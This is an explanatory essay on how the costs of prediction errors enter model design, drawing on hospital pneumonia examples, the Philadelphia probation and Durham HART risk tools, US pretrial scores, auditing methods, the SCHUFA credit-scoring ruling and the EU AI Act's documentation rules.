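In this case, predicting probabilities only moves the value judgment from the treatment decision to the labelling rule. Douglas's argument applies even more strongly here than in her own example. A pathologist's leaning can cancel out when two groups of rats are compared, but one patient's probability involves no comparison that could cancel out a radiologist's leaning. Following Betz, engineers could publish the results of both labelling rules, so that doctors see how much the radiologists disagree.

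Someone also has to decide what the model should predict, such as a shadow on an X-ray, a laboratory-confirmed infection or a patient's chance of benefiting from antibiotics. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate predictions of any of these, but it can't determine which the hospital should want. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, make the general point that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

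#### The data

Engineers who train a model for probabilities no longer need to judge the harm of errors and add or delete cases to reflect it, but they still decide which patients to include and how many. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 similar adults, 1,200 of them with pneumonia, and 100 infants, 12 with pneumonia. The model might give both groups a probability of 12%. But a 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 13% for the adults and from 7% to 20% for the infants, so at a threshold of 10% the hospital is much more likely to be making the wrong decision about the infants.

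Harrell asks for such intervals along with every risk estimate. They reduce the problem by warning doctors, but they don't improve the predictions for infants. More data would improve them, but collecting data costs money. Douglas reports that a two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost about $3 million. The dioxin study had 50 female rats at each dose, so if a dose caused cancer in one more rat in a hundred, the researchers could expect to see only half an extra case. A builder who can afford another 5,000 X-rays has to decide whose predictions to improve, even if the model outputs probabilities.

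#### The features

Features are the facts about each patient that the model uses, such as age or a pattern on an X-ray. If engineers leave out age, the model can be calibrated overall and still give younger and older patients the same probability, even when their risks are very different.

Johnson's argument is strongest here. Builders who never set a cost ratio still choose the model's features, which determine which differences between patients can affect their treatment. Producing probabilities therefore only moves the builders' value judgment from the cost ratio to the choice of features. If a model ignores age, a doctor can correct its output only by knowing that it does and how much age matters. Using every available feature also requires a value judgment, since some tests are expensive and some facts are private.

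#### The model's form

With plenty of data, engineers can use a flexible model and determine most of its form from the data. They then make fewer judgments themselves, but this doesn't help where data are missing. In the dioxin debate, some toxicologists assumed that dioxin doesn't cause cancer below a certain dose. Others assumed that the risk is proportional to the dose, so even a small dose carries some risk.

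Suppose a dose of 100 units causes cancer in an extra 20% of animals, and a regulator accepts a risk of one in a million, the limit Douglas gives for US agencies. If risk is proportional to dose, the highest acceptable dose is 0.0005 units. If doses of up to 1 unit are safe, the highest acceptable dose is at least 2,000 times as high. An experiment with 50 animals at 1 unit can't show which assumption is right, because even if risk is proportional to dose, only one extra animal in 500 would get cancer.

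A scientist who followed Jeffrey could give each assumption a probability and average the results. With equal probabilities, the acceptable dose would be 0.001 units, much closer to the result for the proportional model. But someone would have to choose those probabilities with little evidence, a choice much like the one Carnap called practical. Betz would have the scientist report both doses, which would at least show the regulator how much the acceptable dose depends on the assumption.

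#### The loss

Jeffrey and Harrell's position is strongest, and Karaca's weakest, when engineers train a model on log loss or the Brier score, because the engineers then don't need to decide how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Choosing one of these losses still involves a judgment about how much weight to give different decision thresholds, but that judgment matters mainly when the model is too simple to learn every difference between patients.

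#### The stopping point

Engineers often stop training when the loss on held-out cases stops falling, because a model trained for longer begins to learn chance patterns in the training data. If that loss is a proper scoring rule, they can decide when to stop without choosing a cost ratio, so training for probabilities also reduces the value judgment in this decision. But the loss measures performance across all patients. The model might have the lowest overall loss after 20 passes through the data but be most accurate for predicted risks near 10% after 30. A hospital with a threshold of 10% would then prefer the later version.

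Builders also have to decide when to stop improving the model and release it, and Rudner's objection still applies to that decision. They can leave part of it to users by reporting how large the model's errors are at different levels of risk. A hospital with a threshold of 1% could then reject a model that is good enough for another with a threshold of 50%.

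## How have public agencies set and recorded the costs of error?

Police, probation officers and judges decide whom to prosecute, release or supervise closely, partly by predicting what each person will do next. A false positive is someone they treat as dangerous who commits no serious crime, and a false negative is someone they treat as safe who does commit one. The probation department in Philadelphia and the police in Durham, England, each built the costs of these errors into a model's training. Many other agencies use a score that contains no explicit costs and decide separately how to respond to it.

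### Philadelphia asks for a number

In 2005, most people on probation in Philadelphia got the same supervision, a meeting of 10 to 15 minutes once a month. The probation department wanted to concentrate on those most likely to become violent. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes the model that the department developed with the University of Pennsylvania, where the statistician Richard Berk supplied the method. The model is a random forest, which runs each case through hundreds of decision trees and chooses the category with the most votes. A person is "high risk" if the model predicts a charge within two years for murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime, "moderate risk" if it predicts charges only for lesser offences, and "low risk" if it predicts no charges.

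Before training the model, the researchers asked the department's leaders how much worse it would be to overlook a future serious offender than to mistakenly supervise someone else as high risk. The leaders said it would be 10 times worse. Engineers can build such a preference into a random forest by resampling, for example by giving each tree more examples of serious offenders to learn from. But the model trained with this ratio labelled far more people high risk than the department could supervise.

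Under the threshold formula, a cost ratio of 10 to 1 implies a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. In the data for the latest version of the model, 9.7% of all cases led to a serious charge, so a person of average risk would have been above the threshold. The leaders had calculated from staffing levels that they could handle at most about 15% of cases as high risk. After several more attempts, they accepted a ratio that Barnes and Hyatt put at about 2.6 to 1.

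The limit on staff also affected what counted as a serious offence. If the department had included burglary and simple assault, or looked five years ahead instead of two, actual serious offenders alone could have exceeded 15% of cases. Berk (2016) describes random forest forecasts for a parole board that counted simple assault as violent. An arrest for simple assault that the model failed to forecast could therefore count as a missed violent crime for the parole board but not as a missed serious crime for the probation department.

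#### What the 2.6 measures

The figure of 2.6 is the number of false positives for each false negative. On the data used to build it, the model wrongly labelled 11,700 people high risk and missed 4,468 serious offenders. Barnes and Hyatt treat this ratio as the leaders' view of how much worse it is to miss a serious offender than to wrongly label someone high risk, but the ratio of error counts can be very different from the ratio of error costs.

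In the earlier hospital example, treating the 100 patients whose calibrated prediction was 20% leads to 80 false positives and 10 false negatives, a ratio of 8 to 1. The hospital makes the same errors whether its threshold is 2% (a cost ratio of 49 to 1) or 15% (5.7 to 1).

Whether the Philadelphia model was worth using could depend on how much worse a missed offender is than a false alarm. Barnes and Hyatt tested the latest version on 15,088 cases from 2001 that they had not used in training. It labelled 2,253 of them high risk, and 472 of these led to a serious charge within two years, or 3.8 false alarms for each serious offender correctly flagged. At the final report's ratio of 2.6 to 1, the department would have done better to label nobody high risk, but at the leaders' original 10 to 1, the forecasts were worth using. The leaders' first answer may therefore have been closer to their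 real view of the harms than the ratio in the final report.

#### Three versions, three ratios

The department used three versions of the model in turn. The table shows how each performed on the 2001 cases.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use from | March 2009 | April 2010 | November 2011 |
| Cases labelled high risk | 12.0% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
| Serious offenders labelled high risk | 29.9% | 32.4% | 35.0% |
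| False positives per false negative | 1.49 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| Forecasts correct overall | 60.5% | 60.0% | 57.8% |

The leaders accepted more false alarms each time because they found they could handle them. Officers were already supervising many of the people forecast to be high risk as high risk, and almost half of the high-risk group was incarcerated on any given day. Workload therefore explains the changes better than any shift in how harmful the leaders thought it was to miss an offender.

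Each change also required a new model, which took two to four months to go from construction to daily use. The new versions had different predictors and training data too, so the table can't isolate the effect of changing the ratio.

All three models were right less often than a rule that labelled everyone low risk, which would have been correct for 63% of the 2001 cases. Their lower accuracy isn't necessarily a failure, because overall accuracy counts every error equally and the leaders had chosen to give some errors more weight than others.

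The department kept some of its judgments about the costs of error outside the model. Managers told staff to follow the forecasts even when they strongly disagreed, but made an exception for anyone with a history of sexual offending, whom officers moved from low to moderate risk. The department could change that rule without retraining the model.

Barnes and Hyatt's report records who chose the ratio, why it changed and how many errors of each kind the model made. Error costs used in training can be well documented, even if the meaning of the recorded ratio is open to dispute. By the time of the report in 2012, the department had run nearly 115,000 new cases through the three models and was using Model C daily.

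### Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool

Durham Constabulary developed a similar random forest with Geoffrey Barnes, by then at the University of Cambridge. The researchers installed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, in mid-2016, according to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. It learned from about 104,000 detentions by the force between 2008 and 2012. Its three categories were much like Philadelphia's, but it supported a different decision.

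Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) explain in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* that a moderate-risk forecast could make a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme to reduce reoffending that let people avoid prosecution if they completed it. High-risk suspects were not eligible, so someone wrongly forecast as high risk could lose that chance, whereas in Philadelphia the same error meant closer supervision.

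#### Who set the ratio, and what followed

Urwin, who worked for the force, reports in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016) that the force itself decided the cost ratios. She tested HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013. As in Philadelphia, the ratios in her results compare numbers of errors.

| | Data used to build HART | 2013 data |
|---|---|---|
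| False positives per false negative, high-risk category | 2.80 | 2.18 |
| Overestimates of risk per underestimate, all categories | 1.94 | 2.26 |
| Non-offenders labelled high risk per serious offender labelled low risk | 2.19 | 3.07 |
| Serious offenders labelled high risk | 72.6% | 52.8% |
| Forecasts correct overall | 68.5% | 62.8% |

Urwin concludes that the model became more cautious on the new data. It did by the second and third measures, but it became less cautious by the first. The model hadn't changed. Its errors changed partly because it was forecasting cases it hadn't learned from, and perhaps also because serious offending had increased. An auditor of such a system needs to know which errors the agency meant to count and on which data.

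The force most wanted to avoid labelling a future serious offender low risk. Urwin writes that officers who followed HART could be 98% sure of avoiding this error, because only 2.4% of the people it labelled low risk went on to commit a serious offence. But only 11.9% of all suspects did so, so the force could have been 88% sure by labelling everyone low risk.

The focus on low-risk labels also suited the Checkpoint decision poorly, because only the moderate label could make someone eligible for the programme. In the 2013 data, HART labelled 108 future serious offenders low risk and about 730 moderate risk. The force's worst case therefore left out most of the serious offenders HART missed, including those whose moderate label might have made them eligible to avoid prosecution.

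Even the count of 108 depends on what the force called a serious offence. Urwin examined three of these cases, two of them chosen at random, and none had ended in a conviction. In two, the police took no further action after the arrest, and in the third a court found the suspect not guilty. An officer who saw only the label in that third case would not have known how close the vote was: 198 of HART's 509 trees voted for low risk, 196 for moderate and 115 for high.

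#### Was training the only place for the costs?

Weights and thresholds allow many kinds of model to treat some errors as worse than others, but Urwin describes this ability as unique to random forests and gives it as a reason for using them. Her example comes from *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (2009), by Berk, Sherman and colleagues, who worked on an earlier Philadelphia model. By her account, logistic regression missed 99.7% of the people who went on to commit or attempt murder. This is probably because the outcome is so rare that hardly anyone's probability would reach the usual threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught more of these people with the same model.

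Similarly, if engineers had recalibrated HART's votes into probabilities, the force might have been able to choose a new threshold without building a new forest.

#### Publication and closure

Urwin's thesis contains full tables of HART's errors, but Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* that, to their knowledge, the source code is not public. Publishing it might not have helped much, because Oswald and colleagues note that HART had more than 4.2 million decision points, which outsiders would need enormous effort to understand. They propose a checklist for police forces, which includes the more practical step of considering how the force justifies using a tool that is especially cautious about false negatives.

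Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* reports that the police used HART to assess 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021, with about 3,300 high-risk results. The campaign group objects to the deliberate overestimation of risk and wants such tools banned. Kent and colleagues consider the overestimation a value judgment built into the model, but they think an imperfect tool is often better than none, as long as its assumptions are open to scrutiny.

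Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, according to Thompson (2022) in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, or in 2021, according to Kent and colleagues. The force said it stopped because of the work needed to keep refining and refreshing the model to meet ethical and legal requirements.

### Scores with a separate response

Many US courts have adopted the Public Safety Assessment to help judges decide whom to release before trial. It gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and it flags a raised risk of violence. The scores come from nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record, and the scoring rules are public. Local officials draw up a separate table that matches combinations of scores to responses, such as release without conditions or close supervision,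 and judges can depart from it.

Such a table implies a cost ratio. Suppose that, in one county, 20% of defendants with an arrest score of 3 commit a new offence if released without supervision, as do 30% at a score of 4, 40% at 5 and 50% at 6. Suppose also that close supervision would prevent these offences. If officials require it from a score of 4 upward, they accept a 20% risk but not a 30% risk, so they are treating an offence as between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as needless supervision. If they require it only at a score of 6, the ratio is between 1 and 1.5.

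The officials can switch from one policy to the other by editing the table, without changing the score. But they can work out the ratio only if they know the local rates of offending. If those rates fall, the same table implies a higher ratio, although nobody has decided to be more cautious. The table also combines the risk of an arrest with the risk of a missed court date, though these may do very different amounts of harm. A judge who departs from the table can apply a different ratio without writing it down.

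#### Cut-offs that nobody chose as costs

COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in the United States, provides ready-made labels. Kent and colleagues explain that it converts raw scores to deciles, which divide a comparison group into tenths, and labels deciles 8 to 10 high risk. The high-risk label therefore covers the top 30% of that group, however likely its members are to reoffend. If people at the lower edge of decile 8 have a 60% chance of reoffending, an agency that acts on the label is treating a false alarm as 1.5 times as bad as a missed offender. If they have a 20% chance, it is treating a missed offender as 4 times as bad as a false alarm. An agency that adopts the labels unchanged can end up with either ratio without choosing it.

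If an agency has calibrated probabilities and has chosen its costs, the two possible decisions have almost the same expected cost near the threshold. Kent and colleagues therefore go too far when they consider all risk thresholds essentially arbitrary because someone with a score of 29 may get a different label from someone with a score of 30. Their objection is much stronger against thresholds that weren't derived from calibrated probabilities and chosen costs.

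They prefer probabilities to labels because officers can take the context into account. Many false alarms may be tolerable when the result is an offer of protection from domestic abuse, but not when the result is detention. They also warn that untrained staff may treat anything above 0.7 as high risk. A threshold of 0.7 treats a false alarm as 2.3 times as bad as a missed case, whereas the leaders in Philadelphia and Durham wanted missed cases to count as worse.

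#### Leaving the weighing to officers

Other tools rely more on the user's judgment. All 43 police forces in England and Wales use the Active Risk Management System to decide how closely to monitor registered sex offenders. Officers assess 11 risk and protective factors, consider a separate statistical score, and give each person a high, medium or low priority. Kent and colleagues point out that two officers who follow the rules can rate the same person differently. If a rating is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the tool or the officer's judgment caused the error.

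Agencies could learn more by recording when staff depart from a tool's advice. Kent and colleagues recommend that officers document their reasons and that oversight committees track how often officers lower a rating. Without such records, an agency's official threshold may differ from the one its staff apply.

### What people answer when asked for a cost ratio

People asked directly for a cost ratio can give very different answers, as the clinicians who named thresholds for ovarian tumours did. The ratio also depends on the stage of the process. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Philadelphia's leaders chose the opposite ratio, preferring ten false alarms to one missed offender. The two positions are compatible because Blackstone was writing about punishment, while the leaders were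 deciding how often someone should meet a probation officer.

Officials' forecasts are a poor way to learn how they weigh the costs of error. In autumn 2016, Durham's custody officers made their own predictions for 888 cases without seeing HART's. They expected a serious offence in 6.4% of cases, while HART labelled 15.1% high risk. When HART said high risk, the officers agreed only about one time in ten. They may have thought serious offences were less likely, or been more reluctant than the model's designers to label someone dangerous by mistake. Their yes-or-no forecasts can't show which, but asking them for a probability and, separately, about costs could.

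Urwin suggests that officers chose the moderate category to avoid mistakes at either extreme. The figures support this only for high risk, because the officers predicted low risk slightly more often than HART did.

Later results did little to settle whether HART or the officers were more accurate. Thompson reports that in cases from September 2016 to October 2017, HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. A random choice among three categories would be right only a third of the time, although Fair Trials compares HART's figure to a coin toss.

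Barnes and Hyatt advise agencies to let their leaders, rather than statisticians, choose the costs. The leaders start with a rough ratio, look at the errors of a trial model and adjust the ratio until they can accept the results. Philadelphia discarded at least 30 random forests this way. The process shows leaders what a ratio means for their staff, but it can also lead them to choose a ratio based on workload rather than harm, with only the final number on record. An agency could avoid that by also asking its leaders, before any training, at what chance of a serious offence they would want close supervision. If they choose a ratio of 10 to 1 but answer "about 30%", the two answers contradict each other.

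## Which approach makes value judgments easier to see, change and audit?

Philadelphia's probation department built its cost ratio into training, but its researchers still published the ratio. Court officials who use a separate response table may never state one. Whether people can read, change and check a value judgment therefore depends on what they write down and how much information the model's outputs keep, as well as on where the costs enter.

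The table compares four ways for the hospital to apply its 9 to 1 ratio. In both versions of weighted training, pneumonia cases have a weight of 9 and staff treat patients for whom the model's output is above 0.5.

| Design | Where people can read the 9 | How to change it to 4 | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probabilities with a threshold | In the threshold, 0.10 | Set the threshold to 0.20 | A log of thresholds and decisions, and patient outcomes |
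| Weighted training, weight recorded | In the weight and the cut-off together | Move the cut-off to 0.69, or retrain | Every weight and resampling step, the cut-off, and patient outcomes |
| Weighted training, weight not recorded | Nowhere | Recalibrate the outputs, then use 0.20 | Outcomes for patients near the cut-off |
| Expected-cost loss | In the training code | Usually, retrain | The training code, patient outcomes, and a second model that gives probabilities |

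Calibrated probabilities with a threshold make value judgments easiest to see, change and audit, as long as someone logs the threshold and checks the calibration. A recorded weight is nearly as good if the model has fully learned it. Anyone who has the training code can easily read the costs in an expected-cost loss, but they are hard to change. An unrecorded weight is the hardest to see, because the outputs look like ordinary probabilities and users have no reason to suspect that they reflect a cost ratio.

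### Reading the ratio

If the probabilities are calibrated, anyone who knows the threshold *t* can work out the cost ratio without seeing the model:

cost ratio = (1 − *t*) / *t*.

A threshold of 0.10 gives 0.90 / 0.10, or 9 to 1.

With weighted training, a reader has to combine the weight *w* with the cut-off *c* that staff apply to the outputs:

cost ratio = *w* × (1 − *c*) / *c*.

A weight of 9 and a cut-off of 0.5 make one kind of error count 9 times as much as the other. If the hospital later moves the cut-off to 0.69, the ratio becomes 4 to 1, but the training script still contains a 9, so someone who reads only the script will get the wrong ratio.

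A reader also has to find every step that changed the balance between sick and healthy patients. If 3% of the X-rays show pneumonia and engineers balance the two classes by resampling, they multiply the odds of pneumonia by 97/3, or about 32. If they then add a weight of 9 for harm, the total factor is 291. At a cut-off of 0.5, the hospital would treat anyone with a risk above 0.34%, although the 9 is the only number in the script labelled as a weight for harm.

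Even complete records can be misleading, because the training weight doesn't have its full effect on some models, such as certain tree ensembles. If a weight of 9 only tripled the predicted odds, an output of 0.5 would correspond to a risk of 25%, and the hospital's actual ratio would be 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1.

The training code for an expected-cost loss contains separate costs for a missed case and a false alarm, so a reader is less likely to think the 9 corrects for rare cases. But a hospital that buys only the finished model can't see that code.

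### Changing 9 to 4

With calibrated probabilities, the doctors can see the effect of a new ratio before they adopt it. Suppose that last month 300 patients had probabilities between 10% and 20%, with an average of 14%. Raising the threshold to 0.20 would have spared 258 healthy patients a needless treatment and left 42 sick ones untreated. The change is worth making at 4 to 1, where the 42 missed cases count as 168 needless treatments, but not at 9 to 1, where they count as 378. Doctors who find 42 missed cases unacceptable may realise that they consider a missed case more than four times as bad as a needless treatment.

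A hospital that has recorded its weight can do the same after converting the outputs back to probabilities. If it instead retrains with a weight of 4, the new model will differ in other ways too, since training usually involves some randomness. Some patients' treatment will then change for reasons unrelated to the doctors' judgment, and it will be hard to tell which patients these are.

If the weight used in training isn't recorded, a later revision can have the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose doctors want to treat fewer patients and choose a ratio of 4 to 1. If they think the outputs are probabilities, they will set the cut-off at 0.20. This lowers it from 0.5, so they will treat more patients. Combined with the training weight of 9, their choice produces a real ratio of 36 to 1. The hospital can avoid this without knowing the weight by recalibrating the outputs on patients whose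 condition it knows.

Engineers can recalibrate a model trained on an expected-cost loss only if its outputs still separate patients by risk. Otherwise they have to train a new model, which requires the original data or a good substitute.

### What an auditor has to see

An auditor of the threshold design wants to know which threshold staff applied and whether the probabilities near it were accurate. If the hospital stores each probability with the decision that followed, the auditor can recover the threshold for any day. It lies between the highest probability among untreated patients and the lowest among treated patients. If doctors sometimes overruled the threshold, the two groups' probabilities will overlap, and the auditor can look at the patients in that range individually. To check whether the probabilities were accurate, the auditor also needs the patients' outcomes.

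When error costs are built into the training loss, an auditor who wants to check them directly needs the training script, the data and evidence that these produced the model now in use. Retraining is expensive and may not reproduce the model exactly. It is often more practical to infer the ratio of error costs from the model's decisions, which an auditor can do without the maker's help.

### Inferring a hidden cost ratio

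The auditor infers the ratio by finding the true risk, *t*, at which the system starts to act. The ratio is again (1 − *t*)/*t*.

When the system gives a graded output, *t* is the share of patients with outputs near the cut-off who turn out to be ill.

If the system outputs only yes or no, the auditor also needs a reference model, a separate model with calibrated probabilities for the same population. The auditor groups patients by their reference probability and finds the probability at which the system starts treating more than half of the patients in a group. Here are some invented results.

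| Reference probability | Patients | Later found to be ill | Share the system treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 3% |
| 4% | 500 | 20 | 31% |
| 6% | 300 | 18 | 68% |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 93% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 99% |

The share of patients treated rises above half at a risk of about 5%, which implies a ratio of 19 to 1. If the maker's brochure gives a ratio of 9 to 1, the auditor can ask about the difference. In every row, the number of patients later found to be ill matches the reference probabilities, so the reference model seems trustworthy for this population.

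#### How the inference fails

Estimating the ratio implied by a low threshold takes a lot of data. If 20 of 200 patients at the boundary are ill, the 95% confidence interval for their risk runs from about 7% to 15%, so the ratio could be between about 6 to 1 and 14 to 1. With 2,000 such patients and the same proportion ill, the range narrows to between about 8 to 1 and 10 to 1. Near a risk of 2%, an error of one percentage point changes the ratio from 49 to 1 to either 32 to 1 or 99 to 1.

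There may also be no patients near the boundary. The earlier model that gave 100 patients a probability of 20% and everyone else 1.1% leads to the same decisions at any threshold between those two figures, so an auditor could conclude only that the ratio is between 4 to 1 and 89 to 1. Reporting a ratio of 4 to 1 based on the treated patients' average risk of 20% would be a mistake.

Outcomes are often missing for the people a system leaves alone. Suppose untreated patients at the boundary have a 10% risk, but half of the sick ones recover at home without a diagnosis. The hospital's records will show a rate of 5%, and the auditor will infer an error-cost ratio of 19 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Acting on a prediction can also make the recorded rate too low, for example if close supervision prevents half of the offences that people at the boundary would have committed.

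The reference model can also mislead the auditor if the system has information it lacks. Suppose the reference model gives everyone in a group a probability of 10%, but the system's extra information shows that three-quarters of them have a risk of 4% and the rest a risk of 28%. With a threshold of 10%, the system treats only a quarter of the group. The auditor is looking for the point where the system treats half, so they will place the boundary above 10% and infer a ratio below 9 to 1.

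Finally, an auditor can't tell from behaviour alone whether a cost ratio came from a value judgment or a bad prediction. A system that treats patients at a true risk of 5% may have a calibrated model and a ratio of 19 to 1, or a ratio of 9 to 1 and a model that predicts 10% for them. The people who bear the costs are affected in the same way, but a hospital should discuss its values in the first case and recalibrate its model in the second. The auditor needs the system's own probabilities to tell the two cases apart, which is a strong reason to prefer designs that keep those probabilities.

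### The economic argument for separating prediction from values

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, conclude that even a strong preference for fairness should change only how people use a prediction, for example through different thresholds for different groups, and not the prediction itself. They oppose the common idea of hiding race from an algorithm. In their college admissions example, including variables such as race could increase both equity and efficiency.

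Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) generalize this in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. They imagine a planner who fills a limited number of places, such as jobs or loans. Each applicant has an expected outcome *θ*, such as the chance of repaying a loan. The planner gives each group a weight *ψ*, which is larger the more the planner values that group's outcomes. To get the most value from the places, the planner ranks applicants by *ψ* × *θ* and admits them from the top until the places run out.

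This amounts to a separate threshold for each group. If a repaid loan to a minority borrower counts 1.25 times as much as one to another borrower, and the threshold for other borrowers is a 60% chance of repayment, the threshold for minority borrowers is 0.60 / 1.25, or 48%. A planner who used a different weight would choose different thresholds but want the same estimates of *θ*. Distorting the estimates could only destroy information the planner might use.

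The result still holds when the data are biased. An employer may have to predict performance reviews because it can't observe productivity directly, and the reviewers may have been unfair to some groups. Rambachan and colleagues show that the planner should still use the reviews unless she believes they reveal nothing about productivity. With enough data, she can train an accurate model of the reviews, then adjust its predictions for the bias she believes the reviews contain. If she thinks reviewers mark women down by half a point, she can add half a point to women's predicted reviews. Others can then see and dispute her belief about the bias, just as they can with a threshold.

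The argument about equity weights also applies to error costs, though the two aren't the same. It leads to Jeffrey's division of labour, but is based on what maximises welfare rather than on what scientists may properly do.

#### Regulating people who have other values

The planner in this result controls both the model and the decision. Usually a regulator oversees firms that make their own decisions, and some of those firms want to discriminate. In the second half of the paper, the regulator can't see a firm's motives and can only restrict which characteristics the firm uses.

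Without algorithms, the regulator faces a trade-off. Letting firms use many characteristics helps honest firms predict productivity better, but it also lets discriminatory firms pick characteristics that mainly screen out the disadvantaged group. Some discrimination always remains. Rambachan and colleagues measure it as the share of discriminatory firms whose decisions differ from those of an honest firm with the same beliefs and the same number of places.

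If firms use algorithms and must disclose the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, the regulator can find out which characteristics predict productivity. It can then allow firms to use those characteristics, forbid the use of group membership itself, and eliminate discrimination. But if firms disclose only the decision rule, regulation works no better than it did without algorithms. For example, the regulator might see that a firm rejects applicants with employment gaps, but not whether such gaps predict poor work.

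A hospital that publishes a decision threshold of 0.10 appears to treat a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, but outsiders can't confirm that ratio unless they can also check whether the probabilities are calibrated. Separating the probabilities from the threshold therefore helps outsiders audit the value judgment only if the hospital discloses much more than the threshold.

#### Assumptions and objections

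The result about training assumes that the model approaches the true averages for every combination of characteristics as data accumulate. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of regulation sets aside the problems of limited data. If the model is rigid or has too few examples, a planner who cares especially about a small group could reasonably collect more data on that group or weight its errors more heavily in the loss.

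The planner must also be free to apply different thresholds to different groups. If the law forbids this, a planner who wants more equal outcomes may be able to adjust only the predictor. Doing so would serve her aims but hide them in numbers that look like neutral forecasts.

The claim that audits eliminate discrimination rests on stronger assumptions. People with the same relevant characteristics must have the same expected outcome whatever their group, and the regulator must want exactly what honest firms want, which Rambachan and colleagues call a strong assumption. They consider only firms that discriminate out of dislike. They also assume that an audit reveals which characteristics truly matter, but a real auditor would have to work with the firm's own data, including any bias in them. In an earlier version of the paper, they present their results as a baseline, so that anyone who disagrees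 can say which assumption should change.

Many computer scientists instead define fairness as a property of the predictor, for example by requiring that similar people get similar predictions. Rambachan and colleagues object that several popular definitions can't all hold at once, and that a predictor can satisfy one of them and still lead to unequal results. They also cite Cowgill and Stevenson's argument that people may rationally ignore predictions that a planner has manipulated. Doctors who discover that a weight of 9 has inflated their model's outputs might likewise start discounting every output, including the ones they should act on.

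### Changing a threshold without a trace

A threshold is easy to change, which is also its main danger. Anyone with access to the settings can raise it from 0.10 to 0.20 for a week and then put it back. If 50 patients a day have probabilities between those values, averaging 14%, the hospital will leave 350 people untreated that week, about 49 of them with pneumonia. The model doesn't change, so testing it again won't reveal what happened.

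Changing a cost ratio through retraining is more likely to leave evidence, because engineers have to run a script, test the result and install a new model. In Philadelphia, each new version took months. That slowness also protects against hasty changes by one person, which is useful when leaders have debated a ratio and want to keep it fixed.

A hospital can get most of that protection without retraining. It can require two people to approve a new threshold, and record the date, the old and new values, and the reason for each change in a log that staff can add to but not edit. If it also stores the probability behind every decision, an auditor can compare the log with what staff did.

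### Credit scores and the SCHUFA judgment

Separation also makes it easy for a model's maker to deny responsibility. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells these scores to banks and other firms. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had assessed her, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

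Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with a few exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a score is itself such a decision if the firm that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low.

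The Court was concerned about a gap in legal protection. If the bank alone counted as making the decision, OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA. She couldn't get one from the bank either, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Separating prediction from decision should make value judgments easier to see, but here it would have left the applicant with no way to get an explanation.

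According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, national courts have to establish in each case whether the score played a determining role, so the ruling doesn't make every probability a decision. The outcome depends on how clients use the score, which its maker may not control. If a company sells calibrated probabilities and its customers simply follow them, EU law may treat the company as having made a decision.

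Courts and regulators have since applied the ruling. After a consumer with a SCHUFA score of 85.96% had a loan application fail, the Wiesbaden court held that SCHUFA had to explain the specific factors and weights behind the score, as PPC Land reports in *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority ordered the credit agency KSV1870 to stop scoring a complainant for automated decisions without their consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

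Germany has also written new rules for scoring, which were due to take effect in November 2026. The consumer federation vzbv, in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), calls them the country's first comprehensive legal basis for scoring. It says agencies must explain which data influence a score and how, and can't refuse by making a blanket claim of trade secrecy. When a score is decisive for a contract, the person scored can ask for a human review and contest the decision.

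An explanation of the score doesn't reveal the cost ratio, which is implied by the lender's cut-off. If 85.96% was an accurate chance of repayment and the lender refused because of it, the lender was treating a default as at least 0.8596 / 0.1404, or about 6.1, times as bad as turning away a good customer. The applicant could work this out only if they knew that the score was calibrated and that the lender had no other reason to refuse. To understand the decision fully, they would need SCHUFA to explain the probability and the lender to explain its cut-off.

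### What the EU AI Act requires providers to document

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation. Under *Annex IV*, providers must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", the main classification choices, and the key design choices with the reasons for them. They must also document how they labelled the data, which performance measures they used and why those measures are appropriate, and any relevant changes they make over the system's lifetime.

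The annex doesn't mention error costs or cost ratios. A provider that puts a weight of 9 on pneumonia would probably still have to disclose that weight, since it is part of what the system optimises. Providers must also describe trade-offs, but only those made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements, and these may not always include the balance between missed cases and false alarms.

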